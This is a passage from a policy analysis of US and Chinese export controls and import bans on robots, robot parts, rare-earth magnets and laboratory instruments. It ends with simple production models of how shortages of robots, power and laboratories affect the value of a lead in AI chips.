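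The robotics industry has asked for less. The Star's *US sounds alarm over China's humanoid robots amid security concerns* (2026) reports that executives from Scale AI, which supplies training data, and the robot maker Boston Dynamics testified to a House subcommittee in March 2026. Business Standard (2026) lists the proposals from that hearing: put export controls on inference chips (chips that run finished AI models), investigate Chinese robot makers, keep some of their products out of federal purchasing and build more robots at home. A month later Robbins, whose members would benefit, asked for limits on federal purchases and support for American production, but not for controls on exports to China.

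Roller screws are the best candidate for denial among the mechanical parts. Making one takes dozens of turning, heat-treatment and grinding steps, so a new supplier needs skilled workers and special machinery. The coalition's share of the Chinese market is also high. Under the sanctions formula of Hausmann and colleagues, with the same values as before, losing a supplier with 90 per cent of the market costs a country about 84 cents for every dollar it normally spends on the product. For harmonic reducers, where foreign firms have at most 74 per cent of the Chinese market, the loss is 43 cents or less.

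But China spends very little on either part for humanoids. A ban would also have to work against companies that already make humanoids cheaply. Unitree priced its G1 at 99,000 yuan (about $14,000) in 2024, which leaves little room for expensive Japanese and Swiss components. Designers can accept a less precise joint, use another kind of gear, or correct some errors in software. If the controls came before humanoids did useful work, Chinese firms would have years to develop better parts before the shortage could reduce China's output.

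Enforcement would be difficult too. CSET notes that nearly all of these suppliers also serve industries such as cars and aerospace. The parts are small, durable and easy to store, and an exporter often can't tell whether a screw will end up in a robot or a machine tool. Controlling the parts for every use would stop more shipments but cost Japanese and European firms much more in lost sales. Their governments would need to join the ban, because the American share of the market is small.

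The United States has more control over six-axis force sensors, which measure pushes and twists in every direction, because the American company ATI dominates the market. The sensors matter most for delicate work, where robots are weakest, and make up up to 15 per cent of the cost of a humanoid's parts. China has several makers whose sensors are worse but usable, so a ban would probably delay precise robots more than it would reduce the total number of robots. It would also help the Chinese makers improve faster by giving them customers who now buy from ATI.

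Inference chips look more promising because the coalition already controls much of the chip supply chain. However, a robot's chip can be far smaller than a data-centre chip, and smaller chips are easier to make because a single defect ruins less silicon. Manufacturers also sell similar chips for cars and cameras, in quantities that officials couldn't easily track. Existing chip controls affect robots at an earlier stage, because companies train robot models in data centres. If Washington wants to slow Chinese robotics, enforcing those controls seems a better use of its limited staff than trying to restrict exports of motors and screws.

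Denying China finished factory robots would be harder still. CSET reports that four companies control an estimated 75 per cent of the world market: FANUC and Yaskawa of Japan, ABB of Switzerland, and KUKA, a German company that now has a Chinese owner. Under a ban, the allied companies would lose a market that buys more than half of the world's factory robots. China's own makers could supply many of the simple arms that its factories mainly use.

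### The American import ban of July 2026

None of the American measures adopted in 2026 included these proposals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ban of 28 July applies to foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" as well as inverters. The category covers robots that move over land and can navigate or avoid obstacles, including humanoids, four-legged robots and autonomous warehouse vehicles, according to *United States* (2026), a summary by the Chinese research institute CAICT. TecnoAndroid reports that the category includes robot vacuum cleaners but not fixed factory arms.

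As with inverters, the ban blocks new models made abroad, regardless of the company, but lets already authorised models stay on sale. Law firm Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) adds that the ban blocks some modified models, and that sellers can send certain software updates to authorised robots until at least January 2029. The Department of War has granted conditional approvals in batches since September, after considering the security risk and each company's plans to manufacture in the United States.

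The FCC gave Intel a one-year waiver to keep using and servicing certain automated vehicles in its American chip factories, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports* (2026).

Like the ban on inverters, the robot ban leaves China's own supply intact. An analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar told CBS News that the ban protects American developers from price competition but "will not materially slow" Chinese humanoids, because China has a large manufacturing base and other export markets.

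The ban may also slow Chinese companies a little by reducing the data they get from robots used in the United States. Robbins argues that robots improve through use, so every Chinese robot working there brings its maker data and experience as well as revenue. That is plausible for robots that send data back to the manufacturer. But China has many more factories where companies can gather such data, and most American buyers so far have been researchers.

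The ban is easier to justify on security grounds. A robot with cameras and a network connection can map a building, and a hacker who controls it can also move it. Robbins cites a documented flaw that let outsiders reach the controls and video feeds of robots already on sale. Yet the FCC's rule leaves older models on the market, even those from the companies the FCC worries about most, while blocking new models from allied countries until they get approval. A rule aimed only at security would probably depend more on who controls the software and less on where the robot was assembled.

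### What the ban means for American laboratories and factories

American researchers who work with humanoid or four-legged robots depend heavily on Unitree, a Chinese company. The Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group, reviewed 31 papers led by American universities that used such robots and found that 28 used Unitree's machines, according to KrASIA. The review was small and internal, and the group's members want access to imports, but those limits probably don't account for such a lopsided count. Researchers can still buy Unitree's existing models, but they will gradually lose access as those models age and new ones come out only abroad.

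Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, warned in The Robot Report that the ban could cut off researchers and start-ups from cheap Chinese robots "before comparable Western alternatives exist". That would worsen the American shortage of robots. The ban affects few machines, but they are the ones American developers use to test the AI that would control future machines.

American manufacturers also have to rely less on Chinese parts. Robots assembled in the United States will need more than 65 per cent domestic components by value in 2028 and more than 75 per cent in 2029, KrASIA reports. Actuators make up 40 to 60 per cent of the hardware cost, so a robot with only imported actuators would fail the 2028 rule, which allows less than 35 per cent foreign parts, even if every other part were American. Many other parts, including batteries and lidar, now come mostly from China.

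Persona AI, a Houston company that makes humanoids for industry, says robot builders are already competing for scarce actuators, screws and batteries. Peter Cowhey, a former FCC official, called the ban "an incoherent policy of forcing import substitution" because it provides no way to move from Chinese products to American ones. American companies that make robots domestically view the ban more favorably. The chief executive of Standard Bots praised it and asked the FCC to extend it to fixed arms, which his company makes.

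### The October proclamation on factory robots

On 28 October, President Trump signed Proclamation 11077, which opened a separate process covering robots, industrial machinery and their parts, including the factory arms that the FCC ban leaves out. After an investigation of more than a year, the Commerce Department had concluded that imports of these goods threaten national security. Trump agreed but imposed no tariffs, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks* (2026). He told officials to negotiate with trading partners and report within 180 days, around 26 April 2027. If the talks fail, he could impose tariffs or quotas or offer incentives for investment in American production.

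The department found that the United States imports most types of robot and industrial machine and makes fewer than it uses. It also found, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026), that American producers were not using their full capacity. If the only problem were a shortage of factories, the existing ones would be running at full capacity, so the idle capacity suggests that American producers also have trouble with cost, demand or the kind of products they make.

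Tariffs on factory arms would fall largely on allies, since the leading makers are Japanese and European and no American company offers comparable heavy arms. American carmakers and aerospace companies would pay more for the robots they need to expand. The tariffs would also strain relations with Japan, whose companies make many of the parts Washington would have to restrict if it ever tried to cut off China's supply. The decision to start with talks avoids these problems for now.

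### China's controls on legged robots

On 30 November, China announced its own export controls. From 29 December 2026, exporters will need a licence for certain legged robots, joints, software and technologies. The Commerce Ministry says the robots can serve military purposes such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that it will approve applications that meet its requirements (Global Times, *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots, related software, technologies*, 2026).

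Meeting any one of the thresholds is enough to bring a robot under control, unless an exemption applies:

| Property | Robots that walk on feet | Robots with wheels on their legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | At least 80 kg with battery, or 65 kg without | Same |
| Operating temperature | At least 55°C, or −30°C or below | Same |
| Communications | Radio set or satellite link | Same |
| Top speed | At least 20 km/h | At least 25 km/h |
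| Range | At least 15 km | At least 25 km |
| Jump length | At least 60 cm | At least 100 cm |
| Climbing height | At least 30 cm | At least 80 cm |

The hardware control exempts robots with one or two feet unless someone can assemble them into a controlled robot, and this exemption matters more than most of the thresholds. Read literally, the control leaves out most humanoids, whatever their weight, and covers mainly four-legged robots. News reports nevertheless described it as a curb on humanoids. BolNews' *China to restrict exports of large humanoid robots, citing national security* noted that Unitree's R1 humanoid weighs less than 30 kilograms, well below the threshold, but the R1 may be exempt anyway because it has two legs.

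The literal reading is consistent with the ministry's military examples and with a statement by UBTech, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, that the controls will not directly affect its business. The first licensing decisions will show whether officials also read the exemption literally.

The rule on joints is narrow too. It applies to joints designed specifically for the controlled robots, and only if they produce more than 200 newton-metres of torque and more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of their own weight. A supplier in China would apparently not need a licence to sell ordinary humanoid joints to an American company.

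The controls on software and know-how are much broader, because they apply to every kind of legged robot, including humanoids. They cover robot operating systems, simulators, cloud platforms, and systems for collecting data and training models. The ten controlled technologies include those for dexterous hands, flexible joints, combining data from different sensors, and coordinating groups of robots. Motion-control technology for basic research is exempt.

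These controls could clash with the American domestic-content rule. A Chinese maker of robot joints that wanted to open a factory in Ohio, to help its customers meet the 65 per cent threshold, might need Beijing's permission to bring the technology, and Washington can't compel Beijing to give it. On the day China announced the controls, American agencies warned together that Beijing was trying to stop American companies from diversifying their supply chains.

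Customs checks may cause delays even for goods that need no licence. The full Chinese text, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026), requires exporters to declare the specifications of products close to the thresholds. If officials doubt the declaration, they can hold the shipment until they have an answer.

So far the measurable effects are on share prices. After the announcement, Unitree's shares fell by as much as 9.2 per cent and UBTech's by 5.6 per cent. Investors may have expected the companies to lose exports, but BolNews also reports broad declines in Chinese markets, so the controls were not the only possible cause.

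### Magnets give China the strongest leverage

China could do much more damage by withholding magnets. The small, powerful motors in robots use permanent magnets made from iron, boron and the rare-earth metal neodymium. According to Stieler, China refines over 90 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets and makes over 90 per cent of the finished magnets. By the test for a good target, that makes magnets a better choice for Chinese export controls than any robot part is for American ones.

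In October 2025, China announced controls that extended to some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths (Jones Day, *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items*, 2025). The controls resembled the American rules that continue to apply to chips after they are resold abroad. The announcement gave every company that builds motors outside China a reason to look for another supplier.

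Robots do not need many magnets yet. Cheung estimates that Tesla's Optimus contains about 4.5 kilograms of high-performance magnets. At that rate, all the humanoids shipped in 2025 would have needed less than 70 tonnes, about 0.1 per cent of the high-performance magnets China made in 2022. A stockpile of 450 tonnes would supply 100,000 robots. Ten million robots would need 45,000 tonnes, or 70 per cent of China's 2022 output, and no stockpile would last long at that scale.

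This gives the United States some time to build its own supply. In 2025, the Defense Department partnered with the mining company MP Materials to produce magnets from American rare earths. The government has also backed a $1.4 billion project by Vulcan Elements and ReElement, and in January 2026 USA Rare Earth announced a letter of intent for up to $1.6 billion in federal support. But cars, weapons and wind turbines need magnets too, so robot makers will have to compete for what these plants produce.

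### How the United States could get more robots

The case for industrial policy begins with the finding, which Robbins cites from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that only 8.3 per cent of American manufacturers have any robots. He wants a national strategy, tax credits and cheap loans for domestic production, and federal help for small manufacturers that want to try robots before buying. China spends heavily on the same goals, and in July Robbins (2026) told another House committee that its robotics subsidies had totalled more than $20 billion over 2024 and 2025.

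Helping factories adopt robots would probably relieve the American shortage soonest. A small manufacturer can already buy a Japanese robot arm but may not have an engineer who can fit it into the production line. Shared test centres and training address that problem, and they would work with imported robots. Subsidies for American robot factories take longer to work and do little for a company that does not know how to use the robots.

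Parts are harder to get. CSET explains that each robot maker has its own list of components and orders them in small numbers, so suppliers serve larger customers in other industries first. A subsidy for assembling humanoids would increase competition for those parts without necessarily increasing their supply. Federal money might do more good if it went to magnets, actuators and touch sensors, or if several robot makers agreed to use the same joints and ordered them together.

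Robbins also supports the American Security Robotics Act, a bill to bar federal agencies from buying ground robots made by foreign adversaries. The bill would shield domestic makers from this competition for federal sales without raising prices for private factories and laboratories. It would therefore cost the rest of the economy less than the FCC's ban, though federal agencies alone may not buy enough robots to bring manufacturing costs down.

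The Trump administration has begun moving towards industrial policy. Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026) notes that the October proclamation names investment incentives as a possible remedy and that the Commerce Department has eased steel and aluminium tariffs for some factory robots and components. But most of the restrictions come from executive action, which the next administration could reverse. A company deciding whether to build an actuator factory must guess whether the content rules will still apply when the factory opens, and it won't know until April 2027 whether its imported machinery will face new tariffs.

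## Laboratory automation: an early control on scientific instruments

Since January 2025, the United States has restricted exports of two kinds of laboratory instrument, partly because the data they produce can train AI models. Laboratories matter to AI because a model can propose drugs, materials or genetic changes much faster than anyone can test them. The United States has not restricted exports of robots or power equipment to hold back Chinese AI.

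### One round of experiments

Suppose AI workers are looking for genetic changes that make immune cells better at attacking a tumour. They spend a day choosing 400 designs. The laboratory needs ten days to make the DNA, insert it into cells and grow them, then two days to measure how the cells respond. The AI workers take another day to analyse the results, which help them choose the next 400 designs. A round lasts 14 days, so the laboratory tests about 10,400 designs a year. The table shows what follows from these invented numbers.

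| Change | Length of a round | Designs tested in a year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 days | 10,400 | – |
| Twice as many AI workers | 13 days | 11,200 | 8% |
| Twice as much laboratory equipment | 16 days | 18,250 | 75% |
| Same equipment, working twice as fast | 8 days | 18,250 | 75% |
| Twice as many AI workers and twice as much equipment | 14 days | 20,900 | 100% |

Doubling the AI workers saves only one day. Doubling the equipment lets the laboratory test 800 designs at once, although the AI workers then need four days per round to choose and analyse them. If *n* is the number of AI workers and *L* the amount of equipment, both relative to the starting point, then:

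designs tested in a year = 365 × 400 × *nL*/(12*n* + 2*L*)

This is again the production function with an elasticity of 0.5. AI work takes up one-seventh of the round, so adding one per cent more AI workers increases the number of tests by about one-seventh of one per cent.

The faster laboratory completes 46 rounds a year and the bigger one 23, so the AI workers in the faster one can learn from results twice as often, an advantage the totals don't show. Robots that work through the night can speed up sample handling and measurement, but not cell growth.

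The table also gives every design the same chance of working, although extra AI workers might choose better ones. If one design in 200 works at the start, doubling the AI workers would find as many good designs as doubling the equipment only if it raised the success rate to about one in 123. That may be realistic in a field with plenty of data, but where data are scarce, the AI workers have little basis for better choices until the laboratory has run more experiments.

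### The January 2025 rule

The Commerce Department's rule, *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (Federal Register, 2025), took effect on 16 January 2025, four days before President Biden left office. It created control number 3A069, which covers two categories of equipment.

One category is flow cytometers, which pass cells one at a time through a laser beam and measure the light from fluorescent labels on the cells. The rule covers cytometers and cell sorters with at least 26 detectors or channels, or "specially designed" for spectral analysis. Spectral instruments record the full range of colours from each label, so researchers can tell more labels apart.

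The other category is mass spectrometers combined with liquid chromatography, which separate the molecules in a mixture and then weigh them. The rule covers only those "specially designed" for top-down proteomics, the study of whole proteins without cutting them into pieces. Many research instruments can analyse both whole proteins and pieces, so which instruments the rule covers depends heavily on how officials interpret "specially designed".

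Exporters need no licence to ship these instruments to Japan, Germany and most other American allies. Applications for China face a presumption of denial because it belongs to both of the country groups that together trigger one, though the rule doesn't name it. The same policy applies to the technology for developing or producing the instruments. Officials review other applications case by case, and some countries qualify for an exception that removes the need for an individual licence. The rule excludes medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised and some that don't need its authorisation, so many hospital instruments aren't controlled.

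The department's main argument was about the data the instruments produce. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025), it described the mass spectrometers as "highly suitable for generating large, detailed biological datasets" and feared that countries of concern would use such data to train AI for military purposes, including human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, new synthetic materials and "possibly biological weapons". Unlike chip controls, which limit a rival's computing power, this rule tries to limit the data available to train its models.

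The Trump administration kept this rule but not the AI Diffusion Rule from the same week. The entry for 3A069 was still in force with the same wording on 12 August 2026, according to *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

### How good a target the instruments are

American companies, including BD, Cytek, Thermo Fisher and Beckman Coulter, make many of the leading research cytometers. Thermo Fisher, Bruker, Waters and Agilent, also American, are major makers of mass spectrometers. But in Japan, Sony makes spectral cytometers and Shimadzu makes mass spectrometers. The American rule applies to an instrument shipped from Japan to Shanghai only if it contains enough American parts or relies on certain controlled American technology. Unless Japan adopts a similar control, Chinese buyers can buy Japanese instruments that the American rule doesn't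 cover.

Chinese laboratories have long bought many of their most advanced instruments abroad, while domestic makers are stronger in simpler ones. Mindray, for example, sells flow cytometers for hospital tests, which need far fewer channels than advanced research does. Cytek, a US maker of flow cytometers, already does some of its production in China, at a factory in Wuxi.

Researchers can also make the same measurements by attaching DNA tags to the antibodies that recognise each protein and counting the tags with a gene sequencer. This costs more per cell but can measure many proteins at once, and China's MGI Tech makes sequencers. Alternatively, a laboratory could keep its old cytometer and run each sample twice with different labels. In the example, that would add two days to the round and reduce the number of designs tested by 12.5 per cent. The data would also be poorer, because two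 separate runs can't show how all the proteins occur together on the same cell. The rule may therefore reduce the quality of Chinese data more than the number of experiments.

The rule does not cover the robots that move liquids and sample plates between instruments. Hamilton, Tecan of Switzerland and Beckman Coulter are leading suppliers, and MGI Tech sells its own automated systems for preparing samples. These robots would be a weak target for controls, because moving liquids accurately is an easier engineering problem than building a spectral cytometer, and technicians can do much of the work instead.

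It is also doubtful that China is short of laboratory capacity. American drug companies rely so heavily on Chinese contract research and manufacturing that they can't replace it quickly, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). These exports are some evidence against the idea that laboratories would hold China back before chips do. They don't prove that China has a surplus, since companies may sell laboratory time to foreigners simply because foreigners pay well.

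Enforcement has been slow in a related case. Between February 2022 and August 2023, the Texas company Plexon sent eight brain-recording systems without a licence to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, which was already on the Entity List. The sales went through a distributor and were worth about $180,000, according to Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Export Control Risks For Medical And Research Technology*. The settlement came three years after the last shipment. Plexon agreed to a $1.7 million penalty, but will not have to pay if it completes an audit and commits no further violations for five years.

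### What would show whether the rule works

Evidence of the rule's effects since 2025 is hard to find. The Commerce Department forecast about 1,170 additional licences a year, but that figure covers all destinations and does not measure how many instruments China failed to get.

The department could publish better evidence. The rule requires exporters to file an electronic record whenever they ship a controlled instrument to China or another country in the same broad group of destinations. Those records, combined with licence refusals, would show how far American shipments fell. FDA-authorised devices are exempt, so their sales offer a comparison. If a company's sales of research cytometers to China fell after January 2025 while its sales of exempt hospital models held steady, the rule would be the most likely cause.

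Lower American sales would still not prove that Chinese laboratories went without the instruments, because they might have bought from Sony or a Chinese company instead. Chinese research papers usually name the instruments used, so counting those names over several years would show whether laboratories had switched suppliers or kept older machines. Testing the department's concern about AI would also require comparing the biological datasets that Chinese and other researchers collect.

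### Medical research and biosecurity

Researchers use advanced cytometers to study leukaemia, vaccines and autoimmune disease. Exempting hospital devices protects diagnosis in China but not the research that leads to new treatments. Patients elsewhere could also lose, because American companies license many drug candidates from Chinese ones. The American government apparently wants to keep that trade for now. The Treasury proposed in October 2026 to ban American investment in much of Chinese biotechnology, but Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Treasury Department And China’s MOFCOM Propose Restrictions On Biotechnology Transactions* (2026) notes that the proposal would not cover ordinary licences for Chinese molecules.

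Instrument makers also lose more than the initial sale, since customers go on buying service and supplies for years.

Given these drawbacks, the control is hard to justify as a way to preserve an American AI lead. It covers only part of the measuring stage, China keeps the instruments it already has, and Chinese laboratories can get similar data in other ways.

The biosecurity case for controls is different because it does not depend on who leads in AI. A biological weapon would be just as dangerous if China had more chips than the United States, and even a short delay to a weapons programme could be very valuable. But such a programme might need only a handful of instruments. A ban that stopped nine sales out of ten could still let it get enough of them, while depriving many ordinary biologists of theirs.

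More specific controls would affect fewer of those biologists. The Entity List already names military institutes. In 2025, the US government stopped funding research in China that can make pathogens more dangerous (gain-of-function research), according to Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security*. Since April of that year, a Justice Department rule has banned transfers to China of some kinds of biological data on as few as 100 Americans. This addresses the concern about data more directly than a ban on instruments does. China also seems to accept the case for restricting dangerous techniques. In October 2026, it proposed banning exports of certain technologies for modifying pathogens, without the exceptions it would allow for ordinary drug development, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

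The best argument for a countrywide ban is that a civilian university or a distributor can pass an instrument to a military laboratory, and American officials may never find out. That argument would be strong for equipment that weapons programmes need and few others use, but it is much weaker for cytometers and protein analysers, which thousands of ordinary laboratories use.

### Building automated laboratories

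The United States is also trying to expand its own laboratory capacity. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for investment in automated laboratories that researchers could operate remotely. In November 2025, an executive order created the Genesis Mission, which is meant to connect the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, their supercomputers and their instruments. The goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, according to Power Magazine's *DOE’s ‘Genesis Mission’ Enlists AI to Double U.S. Research Productivity*.

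The Energy Department announced $320 million for the Genesis Mission's AI work in December 2025 and later included autonomous laboratories among the mission's 26 research challenges, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission* (2026). In July 2026 the mission expanded to 20 federal agencies, which together committed more than $5 billion. The part most relevant to experiments may be the National Science Foundation's plan to spend over $400 million on 20 test beds, described in FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). At Epoch AI's estimated price, $400 million would buy only about 11,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips.

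The foundation is also spending $100 million on datasets for AI, modelled on the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive of protein structures. The 2025 rule is meant to stop Chinese laboratories from producing their own data, but Chinese developers could train on the new datasets if they are equally open.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Washington state, is already running AMP2, an automated system for studying microbes that grow without oxygen. The laboratory's *PNNL Powers Biotechnology, Grid Operations, Nuclear Science* describes a planned network that would let researchers use automated equipment at four national laboratories. Smaller projects test new methods. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NLR Awarded 12 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists one with Lila Sciences, a company that builds AI-run laboratories, to study how electric charge moves through semiconductors.

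Much of Genesis, however, adds computing and software, which the United States is already relatively well supplied with. In its first year it started 297 projects and obtained $2.5 billion in computing resources and technology from partners, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) describes awards for simulation, chip design, scientific software and other research, but none mainly for building a new automated laboratory. Software can still get more experiments out of existing equipment. One of the 12 projects will develop a software assistant to help tune a machine that separates rare isotopes, and this should free hundreds of hours of research time a year.

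China is building automated laboratories too. Its national "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 includes using AI to speed up scientific discovery. Shenzhen has a large automated facility for synthetic biology, and a robot chemist at the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei has made catalysts from Martian meteorites. These projects show that Chinese scientists can build such systems, but they don't show how many experiments China can run or how much of the equipment is imported.

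American laboratories may lose some Chinese suppliers. The BIOSECURE Act bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from Chinese "biotechnology companies of concern", and bars researchers from using federal grants to buy them. The government must publish its first list of these companies by 18 December 2026. MGI Tech is a candidate because it was on the Pentagon's June list of Chinese military companies, according to Mondaq's *National Security Controls And The Life Sciences Sector*. If the government lists MGI Tech, American scientists will no longer be able to use federal grants to buy its sequencers or sample-preparation robots.

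## Whether bottlenecks delay or erase a chip lead

A chip lead that adds little to American output now could add more once the country has more robots, power stations and laboratories, if the lead lasts that long. Whether it does depends on how fast the United States adds them and how fast China gets chips.

### A five-year example

In the earlier production example, output was 2*CX*/(*C* + *X*). The leader had ten units of AI work and one of the complement, while the rival had one unit of AI work and three of the complement. The leader produced 21 per cent more. The table shows the leader's output as a multiple of the rival's if the leader's chips keep providing ten units of AI work for five years while complements grow at the same rate in both countries. The numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

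| Rival's chips | Complements in both countries | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Fixed | Grow 25% a year | 1.21 | 1.41 | 1.64 | 1.91 | 2.23 | 2.59 |
| Fixed | Double every year | 1.21 | 1.94 | 3.10 | 4.63 | 6.28 | 7.70 |
| Grow tenfold in five years | Fixed | 1.21 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
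| Grow tenfold in five years | Grow 25% a year | 1.21 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Grow tenfold in five years | Double every year | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.84 |

If the rival's number of chips stays fixed, the leader gradually gets more output from its chips as complements grow. With unlimited complements, each country's output would equal twice its number of chips, and the leader would produce ten times as much as the rival.

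If the rival's chips grow tenfold, the leader's advantage disappears after about a year when complements grow by 25 per cent annually, and after about four years and five months when they double. Because the rival has three times the complement, it overtakes the leader's ten units of chips with about 1.6 units in the first case and 7.6 in the second.

The production function can be rewritten as 1/*Y* = ½(1/*C* + 1/*X*), so the leader produces more as long as:

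1/*C*(rival) − 1/*C*(leader) > 1/*X*(leader) − 1/*X*(rival)

The left side is the rival's disadvantage in chips, which starts at 0.90. The right side is the leader's disadvantage in complements, which starts at 0.67. Doubling both countries' complements halves the right side, while doubling the rival's chips cuts the left side to 0.40. The outcome depends mostly on the leader's complements and the rival's chips, because each country has plenty of the other input.

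A bottleneck delays the benefits of a chip lead if the leader expands its supply of robots, power or laboratories before the rival gets chips. Otherwise, the bottleneck erases those benefits.

Maintaining the ratio of chips isn't enough to preserve the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader always has ten times as many chips as its rival, both countries' chip stocks grow tenfold in five years, and complements grow by 25 per cent a year. The rival still overtakes the leader after about fifteen months, because chips accumulate faster than either country can use them and the rival has more complements. Real chip stocks are growing much faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year. If both countries' chips grew at that rate, the leader's advantage would last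 only about seven months, even with complements doubling every year. A sensible leader would respond by spending less on chips and more on complements.

A lower elasticity of substitution makes the leader's initial advantage smaller and its eventual advantage larger. With an elasticity of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the leader starts only 3 per cent ahead, but after five years of doubling complements it produces 9.7 times as much as a rival whose chips stay fixed.

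Extending the chip lead also keeps the leader ahead for longer. If the rival takes ten years to increase its chips tenfold, and complements grow by 25 per cent a year, the leader stays ahead for nearly five years instead of one, though never by more than the initial 21 per cent. According to the blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China expects to need ten years to catch up with American chip production, but the essay's account of the race relies mostly on private conversations.

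### Chips that age while they wait

Chips lose value while they sit idle for lack of robots, power or laboratories. American statistics show that equipment in general loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year and buildings 2 to 4 per cent, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a study of how fast an automated economy could grow. Much of that loss comes from obsolescence rather than wear, so keeping a chip in a warehouse doesn't prevent it.

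Suppose the leader buys no new chips and its stock loses 20 per cent of its value a year, while the rival replaces its losses and stays at one unit. After five years the leader has 3.3 units left. If complements have doubled every year, it produces 3.0 times as much as the rival instead of 7.7 times. If they have grown by 25 per cent a year, it produces 1.75 times as much instead of 2.6.

The leader can keep buying chips, but then its early purchases gained it very little. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) reports that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years. A company that leaves chips idle for two years has therefore paid about twice what it would have paid for the same computing power by waiting. If world capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, today's AI chips will make up about 9 per cent of the total in two years and less than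 3 per cent in three.

Because chips age, a country waiting for robots has to renew its chip lead each year. Controls on future chips therefore matter more than the size of today's gap. Ageing also hurts a rival under an embargo, since it can't easily replace its best chips.

### How fast robots and factories could multiply

The number of robots in the world's factories last doubled over six years, growing about 12 per cent a year. Davidson and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, also note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled roughly every two years when demand was high. In the example, with the rival's chips fixed, the leader would produce 1.8 times as much as the rival after five years of 12 per cent annual growth, and 3.8 times as much after five years of doubling every two years. Doubling every year would require a new kind of production, in which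 machines build more machines without waiting for human workers.

Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, who wear phones with cameras and microphones so that it can watch what they do and tell them how to do it better. They estimate that this could double each worker's output, that better organisation could triple the output of firms, and that office workers switching to manual jobs could double the workforce. They round the combined gain to about tenfold.

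That estimate is weak because it relies largely on the gap between average and top performers. A firm may be three times as productive as its competitors because of its machines, location or products, which they can't copy by following advice. A tenfold gain would still matter a great deal. If it multiplied both countries' complements by ten and the rival's chips stayed fixed, the leader in the example would produce 5.2 times as much as the rival. A rival with few chips might not get the full gain, since directing millions of workers takes computing power.

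In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. First, American manufacturing produces value each year equal to about half its physical capital, which suggests two years. They shorten this to about one year because robots can work at night and AI may manage factories better. Second, a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Nobody can build the necessary factories that quickly, so they lengthen this estimate to about a year too. Elsewhere they say "a few years", and they call the paper a rough research note.

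The last stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build almost anything. Davidson and Hadshar base their estimated doubling times of days or weeks on fruit flies and rats. These estimates are too speculative to guide an export control.

### Binder's input-output estimate

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar doubling time from much better data. He assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost and can therefore control robots too. He estimates how fast the economy could grow under that assumption with existing production methods.

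He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries. Binder combines them with data on each industry's equipment and buildings to find the fastest rate at which all these industries together could reproduce themselves. For an economy with a single industry, the calculation would be:

growth rate = (1 − *m* − *d*)/*k*

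For each dollar of yearly output, *m* is the cost of materials, *d* is the cost of replacing old capital, and *k* is the capital required. Suppose *m* is 50 cents, *d* is 5 cents and *k* is 75 cents. The 45 cents left after materials and replacements can then expand the capital stock by 60 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 14 months if growth is continuous. The full calculation solves this for every industry at once, because steelworks need machines and machine makers need steel.

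*The AI Industrial Explosion* sets out such a calculation in detail. The table adds its complications one at a time.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time at today's operating hours | Doubling time if plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
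| Plus delays in building and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Plus some consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of its output and because new factories would have no workers. Robots would remove the labor limit.

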